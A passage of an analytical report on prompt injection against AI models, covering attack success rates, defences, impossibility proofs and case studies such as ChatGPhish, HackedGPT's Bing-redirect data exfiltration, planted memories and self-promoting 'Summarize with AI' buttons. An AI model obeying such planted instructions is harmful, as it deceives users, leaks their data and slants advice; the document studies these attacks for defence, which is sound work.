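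According to the researchers, this happens because an attack tool keeps reusing whatever trick first works. Both tools are supposed to vary their attacks, but they measure variety by wording, so a change of capital letters can count as a new attack. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of the same few tricks learns to resist those but may remain open to others. Any vendor that hardens its model with automated attacks could have this problem unless it checks that the attacks differ in technique.

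### What repeated attempts add up to

The risk can grow quickly when an attacker tries more than once. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred.

Sources disagree about which test produced these figures. The Decoder attributes them to a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company, while VentureBeat and Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to attacks on coding agents. Anthropic's system card, the safety report it published for the model, covers the two tests in separate sections. The benchmark seems more likely to be the source, because The Decoder also gives results of up to 92% for rival models on it.

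If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported figures are lower, slightly so at ten attempts and much more so at a hundred. The likeliest reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Let p now be the chance of success in a particular scenario, and let E stand for the average over scenarios. Then

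E[1 − (1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^k.

The left side is smaller when p varies across scenarios, because further attempts add nothing in scenarios where the attack has already succeeded and little in those where it rarely succeeds.

Suppose that 37% of scenarios resist every attack, and that each attempt on the other 63% succeeds with probability 7.5%. The overall success rates are then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, very close to the reported figures. Other mixtures would fit too, and some of the resistant scenarios might fail after many more attempts. But if the real pattern is anything like this, the average of 4.7% describes neither group, and an attacker who knew which scenarios were weak could expect to succeed in almost all of them within a hundred attempts at each.

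Attempts may also depend on one another. An attacker who sends near-copies of a failed injection will probably keep failing, which lowers the overall chance of success. The sudden breakthroughs in Deep and colleagues' campaigns suggest that attackers become more likely to succeed when they learn from each failure.

### Results for newer models

Attacks succeed much less often against the newest models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for indirect injection on a Gray Swan benchmark.

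| Model | Attacks succeeding within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

Attackers given a single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 4.7% for Opus 4.5, because the benchmarks count attempts differently and probably use different attacks.

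OpenAI has reported similar progress on its own tests. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so the company trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that this attacker's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time. For a later model, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.01% and 2.87%. Indirect injection is therefore still much harder to stop.

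A developer looking for the safest version of GPT-5.6 could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two companies' sets of attacks they looked at. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Sol did worst, at 3.77%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Sol was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models.

More independent results appeared in late 2026, when Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and that Anthropic's models did almost as well. Attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The choice of model can thus matter far more than hardening a prompt, which gave Huang and Deng a four-fold reduction.

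Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes its results more credible than a score on a public benchmark. But its attacks come from public competitions, and many may predate the newest models. If so, the low attack success rates show resistance to a large set of good attacks, but not to an attacker who adapts to a particular model. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks in long business tasks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

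A model's resistance to repeated attacks also depends on where it is used. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

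These results come from trained models, sometimes with other safeguards, so they don't show how much a hardened prompt adds on its own. They also come mostly from tests of agents' actions rather than their replies.

### Defences that held, and how much that proves

Some defences have withstood adaptive attacks. He et al. trained two small models to reason, before each action, about whether it served the user's task. They also rewarded their automated attacker for finding new techniques, so that the models would not be trained on rewordings of the same attacks. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates against the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. A similar system described by Help Net Security also kept attackers to 10% or less after around 250 tries, and the hardened model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95%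 against 61.86%).

That second figure matters because a defence can lower the attack rate by making the assistant useless. In the same tests, a detector that discards suspicious documents blocked slightly more attacks than the new system. But the assistant it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks under attack, because the detector had often discarded data the assistant needed.

Both trained systems were tested against adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, so each case moves the rate by 2.5 points. Their check also applies to actions, so it may not flag a summary that contains an attacker's figure, because the user did ask for a summary.

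Other encouraging results come from weaker tests. Dhouib and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0% with RAISED, their training method, but they tested it only against fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks each tool call against written rules. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the adaptive attack was a single handmade template used against a small model, and it was probably a poor attack, since it did worse than the attacks that weren't adapted to Progent.

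The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to Anthropic's system card. Some risk could still remain, even if future attacks resemble the tested ones. When n independent trials all fail, the true success rate p could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%.

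The calculation covers only attacks like those the testers tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in a mode that approves actions automatically. Testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. By the same rule, the true rate for attacks like theirs would be at most about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, or about 4% if only the 72 scenarios were. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

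Rehberger's attack contained no harmful instruction. He set up a website and its files so that the assistant would take reasonable steps to summarise a page and run his code as a side effect. This arguably isn't prompt injection, since the assistant never obeyed him. The commissioned test may therefore have been accurate about the attacks it covered, but those 720 failures did not show that this one could work.

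Results can also change from one model to the next. Every attempt on Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, but VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker beat the later Opus 4.8 in such an environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards on. Either the newer model was weaker in that setting or the attacker had improved, and in both cases a developer would have been wrong to rely on the earlier zero.

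## What the impossibility proofs cover

Tests can expose a weak defence, but no number of failed attacks proves that a defence is secure. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to prove that certain defences can't be perfect. Each proof covers one kind of defence under particular assumptions, which often exclude what developers use.

### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. The paper proves that no such program can simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe.

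Let X be the space of possible prompts, f(x) the risk score of a prompt x, and τ the threshold below which a prompt counts as safe. A rewriter D turns each prompt into another prompt, and the three requirements are that

- D is continuous,
- D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ,
- f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

The theorem also assumes that f is continuous, that X contains both safe and unsafe prompts, and that X is connected, which roughly means it has no gaps.

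In the simplest case, a prompt is a number x between 0 and 1, its risk equals x, and the threshold is 0.5. The rewriter D leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged because those prompts are safe. As x approaches 0.5 from below, D(x) therefore approaches 0.5 too, and because D is continuous, D(0.5) = 0.5. That prompt's risk is not below 0.5, so the third requirement fails. The general proof uses the same idea. A continuous rewriter that leaves all safe prompts unchanged must also leave the prompts on the edge of the safe region unchanged, and the risk of those prompts is not below the threshold.

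Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the reasoning is probably free of errors. But Lean can't check whether the proofs' assumptions accurately describe a chat assistant.

The theorem rules out very little. Consider a rewriter that leaves every prompt with a risk x below 0.5 alone and replaces every other prompt with one of risk 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. It is continuous and makes every prompt above 0.5 safe, failing only on the single prompt with a risk of exactly 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that such a failure is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign.

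They also claim that the impossibility still holds if the rewriter may slightly change the risk of safe prompts. But their theorem for that case guarantees only that some prompt's risk after rewriting is near the threshold, possibly below it. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a rewriter could multiply every risk up to 0.5 by 0.98 and reduce every higher risk to 0.49. This rewriter would be continuous and make every prompt safe, and it would never change a safe prompt's risk by more than 0.01.

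Real prompts are strings of tokens, so there are gaps between one prompt and the next. If one prompt has a risk of 0.4 and the next has 0.6, a rewriter can keep the first and replace the second with it, and there is no prompt at 0.5 for it to fail on. Bhatt and colleagues respond that a continuous surface can be drawn through any finite set of measured risks. This is true, but some points on that surface correspond to no text, and the point where the rewriter fails may be one of them.

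They therefore prove a separate version for finite sets of prompts. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts alone and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. If u is an unsafe prompt, its rewrite D(u) is safe, so the rewriter leaves D(u) unchanged, and both u and D(u) end up as D(u). A program that replaces every dangerous request with the same harmless one does this routinely, as does an assistant that gives the same refusal to many requests. Since the original prompt can't always be recovered from its rewrite, a developer who wants to investigate attacks should log prompts before rewriting them.

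Most prompt-based defences fall outside the theorem. A warning, a delimiter or a repeated question changes safe inputs as well as unsafe ones, so it breaks the second requirement. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to the model's design, filters on replies, human review, and classifiers that block some prompts. The theorem therefore covers only a single program that smoothly rewrites suspicious text, and few developers would rely on that alone.

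### When a whole region stays unsafe

A stronger version of the theorem shows that a whole region of prompts can stay unsafe, instead of a single point on the threshold. This version needs an extra condition,

G > ℓ(K + 1).

G is how steeply risk rises from the threshold into the unsafe region. K limits how far apart the rewriter can push two prompts, relative to their original distance. ℓ is the most a prompt's risk changes per unit of distance the rewriter moves it.

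To see where the condition comes from, take a prompt z whose risk is exactly at the threshold and which the rewriter leaves unchanged, and an unsafe prompt x at distance d from z. The rewritten x is at most Kd from z, so it is at most (K + 1)d from x. Rewriting can therefore lower the risk of x by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. If the risk of x exceeds the threshold by more than that, x stays unsafe after rewriting, and so do all prompts close enough to x.

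In the one-dimensional example, the condition can't hold for any rewriter that moves a prompt. Risk changes by exactly the distance moved, so G and ℓ are both 1, and 1 is never greater than K + 1. The condition holds only when risk rises more steeply beyond the threshold than it changes along the rewriter's moves. This can happen when the rewriter moves prompts in a direction that barely lowers their risk, as if risk rose steeply to the north on a map and the rewriter pushed prompts mostly east. A developer can avoid this by building a rewriter that pushes prompts south.

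Bhatt and colleagues tested the stronger theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They scored prompts on a grid whose axes were how indirectly a prompt asked for unsafe content and how much it invoked authority. The grid had 82 filled cells, 66 of them above the threshold. In the first check, the rewriter changed nothing, so every unsafe cell stayed unsafe. In the second, they used a rewriter that nobody would deploy, which moved prompts at almost a right angle to the direction that would have reduced their risk. The theorem correctly predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and 65 others did too.

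The researchers also tried rewriters that moved prompts in jumps, which breaks the continuity requirement. When a prompt could move only one cell, 55 cells stayed unsafe. With a limit of five cells, three stayed unsafe, and with a limit of eight, none did. Giving up continuity can therefore remove every failure the researchers had measured. However, these were calculations on a map, so they don't show whether users would still have received useful answers.

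The choice of threshold can determine whether the theorem applies. On an earlier map of GPT-5 Mini, no prompt scored above 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.5 no prompts counted as unsafe and the theorem did not apply. In a later run with the threshold at 0.3, 7 of 14 cells counted as unsafe.

### Filters that do less work than the model

Developers more often use a filter that passes or rejects each prompt than one that rewrites it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that do much less computation than the model they protect. They consider this the realistic case, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and developers would then have to make the filter safe.

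The main theorem states that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working at once. Roughly, uncovering the harmful content of a prompt takes more computation than the filter can perform, but the model has enough time to do it.

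A milder form of this gap between filter and model has appeared in practice. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) cites earlier work in which smaller models were immune to requests written in cipher, while GPT-4, the most capable model tested, was the most vulnerable. A small filter could therefore miss an encoded message that a larger model can read.

However, the theorem shows only that such a model exists, not that every model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues built one for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts in which thieves took more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to trust a filter completely, but the model in the proof runs a special procedure to uncover hidden requests, which an ordinary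 assistant presumably lacks.

Other versions of the proofs cover much more powerful filters, but they assume that the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a matching key that lets the attacker send it hidden requests. A model that works with the attacker is a different problem from a stranger's note in a shared folder. Another version covers filters that edit prompts, but only if the edits are mild enough for a certain kind of hidden watermark to survive.

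A separate theorem covers filters on replies. For every model, there exist a modified model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the modified model's harmful replies from the original's safe ones, even if the filter does more computation than the model. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this standard. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Harm is easy to recognise in the solver example, because code can compute the right conclusion. A summary of a stranger's document is closer to the hard case, since there may be no reliable test of whether the summary misleads.

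The filtering results don't count against a hardened prompt, because the model itself reads and applies it. If anything, they favour defences inside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence, which supports training the model well rather than relying on a small detector in front of it.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) consider the model itself. Their main claim is that if training makes an undesired behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. One of their theorems covers something quite close to a hardened prompt.

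They give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
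- Whatever text comes first, the average score of sentences from P₋ is at most some negative number γ.
- The two sources stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence must on average be more likely under P₋ than under P₊, with the logarithm of the ratio above some constant β.

Under these assumptions, for any small ε, there is a prompt of about

(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

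sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is writing. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source are

[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Each sentence typical of that source multiplies the odds by roughly e^β, so even a tiny starting weight grows quickly. Suppose α is about two in a billion, so that log(1/α) is 20, with β = 10 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

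The second theorem covers a fixed aligning prompt placed before the attacker's text. It needs further assumptions about how similar the two sources are, and it holds only with high probability. The vulnerability remains, but the attacker has to write more, by an amount roughly proportional to the length of the aligning prompt. With the values estimated for one behaviour, and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, an aligning prompt of ten sentences adds about 20 sentences to the attacker's text. The paper suggests that a limit on prompt length could therefore act as a safeguard in theory, but an assistant that summarises contracts has to accept text longer than such a limit would allow.

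Generating several replies and showing only the best-behaved one helps even less. Choosing the best of n replies lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by (log n)/β sentences. For a hundred replies with β = 10, that is less than half a sentence.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 13B Chat, the model lost its trained behaviour after a few sentences, and a default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They couldn't extract the two sources from the model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. The results fit the theory but don't establish that a real model is built this way. Based on signs they found, they also conjecture that safety training lowers α while raising β, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out once an attacker finds the right text.

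The assumptions are open to criticism. Any distribution can be split into two parts in some way, so assuming a mixture alone rules out almost nothing. The result also depends on two stronger conditions, that the ill-behaved part keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt and that the two parts never become alike. A model whose bad behaviour disappeared whenever the system prompt forbade it would break the first. The common summary, that any behaviour with non-zero probability can be brought out, omits both conditions.

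Su and colleagues note that Wolf and colleagues' framework treats a model as a generator of single sentences and assumes that its output splits into a good part and a bad part. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation. Their guarantee covers only the next sentence, and longer replies would need a score for the whole text.

Another problem with applying the theorem to hijacked replies is that it scores a sentence without its context. This works for insults, which are rude in almost any conversation, but whether "the formula is unsatisfiable" is correct depends on the formula. Someone could probably extend the framework to score a sentence together with its context, but would then have to show that a model contains a source of text that misreports results whatever it has just read. The theorem also assumes that the attacker writes everything between the aligning prompt and the reply.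 In the solver example, the attacker writes only one note, and the input also includes the user's question and the solver's verdict.

Su and colleagues offer a proof under different assumptions. They divide a prompt into a subject and a way of asking about it, and allow the attacker to change only the way of asking. They also assume that safety training leaves in place the harmful answers a model learned earlier, and conclude that such attacks can't be fully prevented. Much of the argument depends on those answers still being available. The framework also fits injection poorly, because an attacker who plants a false total in an invoice changes the subject of the text, which the framework doesn't allow.

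### No guarantee and certain failure

Proving that nobody can guarantee a defence will work is weaker than proving that it will fail, and Pant and colleagues don't clearly distinguish the two. They want a model to make the same decisions about refusing, calling tools, directing requests and saving to memory when untrusted text is reworded or re-encoded without changing its meaning. They are right that correct behaviour in training can't guarantee correct behaviour everywhere, because a text can be reworded in endless ways and training covers only finitely many.

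The proof's conclusion that the model must get some rewording wrong doesn't follow. Testing a calculator on a thousand sums doesn't prove that it will get the next one right, but it may still be right every time. The accompanying small experiment fits the weaker conclusion that the model isn't guaranteed to get every rewording right. Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small open models, and neither model complied, although the length and framing of the replies changed.

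The property in the theorem covers only decisions such as refusals and tool calls, so a model could satisfy it perfectly and still write a false summary. A design that the theorem doesn't cover can also be unsafe. Pant and colleagues name ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens, as an example of the separation they call for, but many attacks on ASIDE models still succeeded.

### Why a proof gives no attack rate

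The result by Wolf and colleagues most directly supports the claim that free-text replies carry a residual risk, because it concerns the model's own text and allows for an aligning prompt. The informal argument from emails that look identical to the assistant supports the same claim with fewer assumptions, at least where nobody can check what the email claims. The trilemma and the filtering theorems each limit one component that a developer can replace or supplement. None of these results rules out using ordinary code to print a correct answer that it has computed from trusted data.

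Even a flawless proof that some attack works would leave open how often users receive hijacked replies. For a given assistant, the chance that a reply is hijacked is

Σ Pr[an attacker's text is x] · Pr[the reply is hijacked, given x],

summed over every possible text x. An impossibility proof shows at most that the second factor is above zero for some x. It doesn't show how far above zero, or whether any attacker will find that text. Language models normally give every possible next token some probability, so a wrong answer has a non-zero chance even when nobody is attacking. That chance could be one in ten or one in a trillion.

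Bhatt and colleagues give a formula for the minimum size of the band of prompts at or just below the threshold, but nearly all of those prompts count as safe. This minimum shrinks rapidly as prompts vary in more ways. Suppose the band is 0.1 wide and risk changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. In one dimension, the band's guaranteed length is at least 0.05. In ten dimensions, its guaranteed volume is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and real prompts differ in far more than ten ways. The true volume may be much larger, but it still wouldn't be an attack rate, because attackers don't choose prompts at random.

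The theorem by Wolf and colleagues comes closer to a usable number because it gives the length of a prompt that would work. But that length depends on α and β, which they could only estimate from a stand-in. The theorem also doesn't show how hard it would be to find the prompt without seeing inside the model. If its assumptions hold for today's assistants, the theorem applies equally to Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, although attackers compromised Nemotron about 40 times as often.

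## What a hijacked reply can do without touching a tool

The damage from a hijacked reply depends on what the user does after reading it. For *ChatGPhish*, a report published on 29 May 2026, researchers at the security company Permiso added a block of instructions to a web page, opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to click. The notice came from the page but appeared in ChatGPT's reply, in its usual formatting.

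### Alerts, QR codes and tracking images

The attack relies on the chat website as well as the model. Models usually write replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images, and the website converts it for display. When Permiso tested ChatGPT, the website displayed links and images from an outside page as working parts of the reply, without labelling their source.

In a second version of the attack, the reply contained a QR code. With an ordinary link, a browser can show where it leads before the user clicks, an employer's filters can block the address, and a password manager may warn that the site is the wrong one. A QR code bypasses these defences because the user opens the address on a phone.

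A third version used an image to track the user. Displaying the reply sent a request to the attacker's server without a click, and the server recorded the user's IP address, browser type and the time. This doesn't expose the conversation, but it can confirm that a particular person has read the page through ChatGPT, which would help an attacker plan a more targeted message.

Permiso had earlier manipulated Microsoft Copilot's email summaries in a similar way. It considers web pages more exposed than email, because email passes through spam filters and link scanners before anyone reads it. However, the attacker still has to control some text on a page that the user chooses to summarise, which is easy on a software project's description page and much harder on a bank's home page. Permiso's report describes only successful demonstrations and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack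 was possible but not how reliable it was.

Permiso first reported the problem through OpenAI's bug-reporting programme on 29 April 2026. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the attack from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, and the programme classed the problem as not applicable, then later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked about the wider impact on 7 May. Its timeline, which ends with publication, lists no fix.

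### Comments, search results and memories

Researchers at Tenable, another security company, had already hijacked ChatGPT's replies through web pages. Their November 2025 report, *HackedGPT*, covers seven weaknesses and techniques, most of which they studied on GPT-4o. ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to open web pages, and SearchGPT had no access to the user's saved memories. This setup resembles Willison's quarantined model and has the same gap, because the second model still writes text that the user reads. The researchers left instructions in a comment under a blog post on their own site. When they asked for a summary of the post, SearchGPT followed the instructions and ended the summary with a link to a malicious site.

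In another test, the researchers built a website about their own team, which they called the LLM Ninjas, and waited for it to enter the search index. They then asked ChatGPT about the team without naming a page, and the reply followed instructions planted on the site. They chose an obscure name so that few other pages would compete with theirs. An attacker who wanted to control answers about a popular subject would first have to get a page into the search results.

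The effect could outlast a single reply. ChatGPT rereads the conversation at each turn, so the researchers had SearchGPT end its answer with instructions that ChatGPT followed when the user next wrote. They hid the instructions on the opening line of a code block, where the website failed to display anything after the first word. SearchGPT could also get ChatGPT to save an instruction as a memory that affected later conversations.

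OpenAI has fixed some of these problems. One attack used a link that opened ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in and sent it automatically. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* credits OpenAI with adding protections against this. For the search attack, Tenable listed no solution as of July 2025, and the November report showed it working on ChatGPT 5. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* still described the memory attack as unpatched in January 2026. OpenAI may have changed any of this since.

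Tenable also acknowledges related tests that the Guardian published on 24 December 2024, soon after ChatGPT's search tool became widely available. The Guardian built a mock product page for a camera and hid text on it that made ChatGPT's assessment entirely favourable, even when the page included bad reviews.

### Planted recommendations

Ordinary businesses now use similar methods to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included finance, health and law. A typical company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts added a paragraph of marketing copy. Freely available software generates the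 buttons, so a website owner needs no expertise.

The company's text arrives in the user's message, so an assistant that ranks instructions by role gives it the user's authority. The harm may come weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button and asks for advice. Microsoft illustrates this with an imaginary finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier that the assistant recommended.

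Microsoft doesn't document any real user receiving or acting on a slanted recommendation. Its figures cover attempts, and it reports that their success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, testers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot.

Saving a memory is a kind of tool call, so ordinary code can ask the user before saving anything. Once a planted memory is saved, though, it can influence replies that use no tools.

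### When the user attacks the operator

The person typing to a company's public chatbot may be the attacker. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to agree to sell a new SUV for one dollar. The reply embarrassed the dealer when the visitor posted the conversation online, but it didn't deceive the visitor, who had written the instructions himself.

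An operator in this position risks ridicule, a dispute over whether it must honour what the chatbot wrote, and disclosure of anything confidential in the system prompt. Warnings and source labels don't help, since the reader already knows how the reply came about. But the operator is well placed to use bounded replies, because it has its own price list and refund rules. A chatbot that writes free prose can still say something embarrassing about the company, so the operator has to decide how much free prose it needs.

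### How common planted instructions are

Google searched the public web for injections and published its findings on 23 April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive of mostly static pages that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. A program first looked for well-known injection phrases. Most matches were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection. Google therefore used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

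Many of the injections Google found were pranks, such as telling assistants to change their tone. Some website owners asked assistants to add useful context to a summary, which may help the reader. Others tried to get their business promoted over rivals, or to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data and some tried to delete files, mostly by crude means. Google found little sign of the advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

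Injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots.

The 32% figure may leave out most attempts to hijack a reply. Google's post labels only data theft and destruction "malicious" and lists promotion separately. If the figure follows those labels, it mainly tracks attacks on files and data, and there is no comparable trend figure for attempts to slant what assistants tell people.

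Google's method would miss injections with unusual wording, and Common Crawl excludes emails, private documents and most social media. A count of pages can't show how many people are exposed, since one comment on a popular news site could affect more readers than a thousand pages that nobody visits. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*, written for people who work on search rankings, warns that reviews and other user-written text can carry instructions for AI systems.

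The Google and Microsoft findings suggest that self-promotion is a common motive. A company can profit without controlling every reply, because a slight preference for its product, repeated across many conversations, could be worth far more than the cost of a hidden sentence.

### How serious a false sentence is

Some developers treat manipulated text as a lesser problem than manipulated actions, and CaMeL's designers excluded it from their system's guarantees. Belshaw, in *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon*, reports a similar response from Google to an attack called HashJack. The security company Cato had shown that AI assistants in several browsers read instructions an attacker had put after a # sign in an otherwise legitimate web address, although the browser never sends that part of the address to the website. According to Belshaw, Google called this "expected behaviour".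 His personal blog is weak evidence of Google's reasons, and in its own post on injected pages Google treats indirect injection as a serious threat.

A hijacked reply is probably less harmful than a hijacked tool. The harm is done once a file is stolen, but a false sentence does nothing until someone believes it, and the reader may know better, check the claim or lose interest. A stranger could also have published the same lie on a web page for people to read without an assistant. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) makes the related point that Permiso's attack doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself.

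A hijacked reply can make a lie more believable. A warning about someone's ChatGPT account would look out of place in the description of a software project, but in ChatGPT's reply it seems to come from the company that runs the account. The reply can also make a lie more prominent, for example by ending a summary with a line from a comment that few readers would have scrolled down to. It can also hide information that the attacker couldn't hide otherwise. A seller who plants a sentence on a review page can't stop people from reading the bad reviews below it, but a hijacked summary can omit them.

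The user can also do things that the developer never let the assistant do. An assistant with no payment tool can't send money, but its user can, and could be tricked into doing so by a false invoice in a hijacked reply. Restricting the assistant's tools therefore doesn't restrict what an attacker can persuade the user to do.

A hijacked reply does less harm than a hijacked tool call when the user can easily check the answer or reverse a decision based on it, but developers shouldn't assume that either will be possible.

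### Whether users notice

There is little direct evidence on whether people notice a hijacked reply. Permiso, Tenable and Microsoft all argue that users tend to trust what an assistant tells them. This is plausible, but none of the three reports tested it on users. The demonstrations show what can appear on the screen but don't measure how many people would believe it or click.

The reports also don't measure whether source links or warnings help, and the attacks they describe give reasons to doubt it. A source link is useful only if the reader opens the page and can see the problem there. In Tenable's search attack, the website recognised SearchGPT and sent it a different page from the one people saw, so a careful user who followed the link would have found nothing wrong. In the HashJack attack, the page belongs to a legitimate website and the instructions are in the address, so naming the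 website could make the reply more convincing.

Another weakness of warnings written by the model is that the same model is under attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's injection-trained Llama, for instance, failed to flag nearly half of the injected emails. Such unreliable warnings could even do harm if users assume an email is clean because its summary has no warning.

Microsoft advises users who doubt a recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. This may expose an unsupported recommendation, but a model influenced by a planted memory can probably also produce plausible reasons. Microsoft's advice to check the list of saved memories seems more reliable, because a user can read the planted entry without relying on the model's explanation.

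### What the display can stop

The program that displays a reply can prevent some of these harms whatever the model writes. When Tenable tested ChatGPT, OpenAI already had such a defence, a check called url_safe that ran on most links before they were shown. It examined the domain, other parts of the address and the conversation so far, and removed any link it classified as unsafe.

Tenable bypassed the check using Bing links, because the check always accepted Bing's domain. Bing gives each search result a bing.com address that forwards the reader to the real site, so any website in Bing's index had an address that would pass. The researchers also used these links to send out private information. They couldn't alter the links, so they had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet, then had ChatGPT display the links in the order that spelled out the information. Displaying each link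 sent a request for it, so the sequence of requests revealed the text.

Developers can correct this mistake in one rule by having the program follow a forwarding address to its destination before judging it. A stricter program could refuse to make any outside address clickable or to load images from addresses in the reply. Blocking those images would stop tracking images and the QR codes that Permiso used. Users would lose some useful links and pictures. The hidden code-block text needs a different rule, which would require the website to show the user everything in a reply that the model will read again later.

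| Harm | What the display can do | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | Remove it, or show its full destination | An address or phone number written as ordinary text |
| Tracking image | Refuse to load outside images | Nothing, if there are no exceptions |
| QR code | Refuse to load outside images | A code drawn with text characters |
| False account alert | Show real alerts only outside the reply | The wording, for users who don't know this rule |
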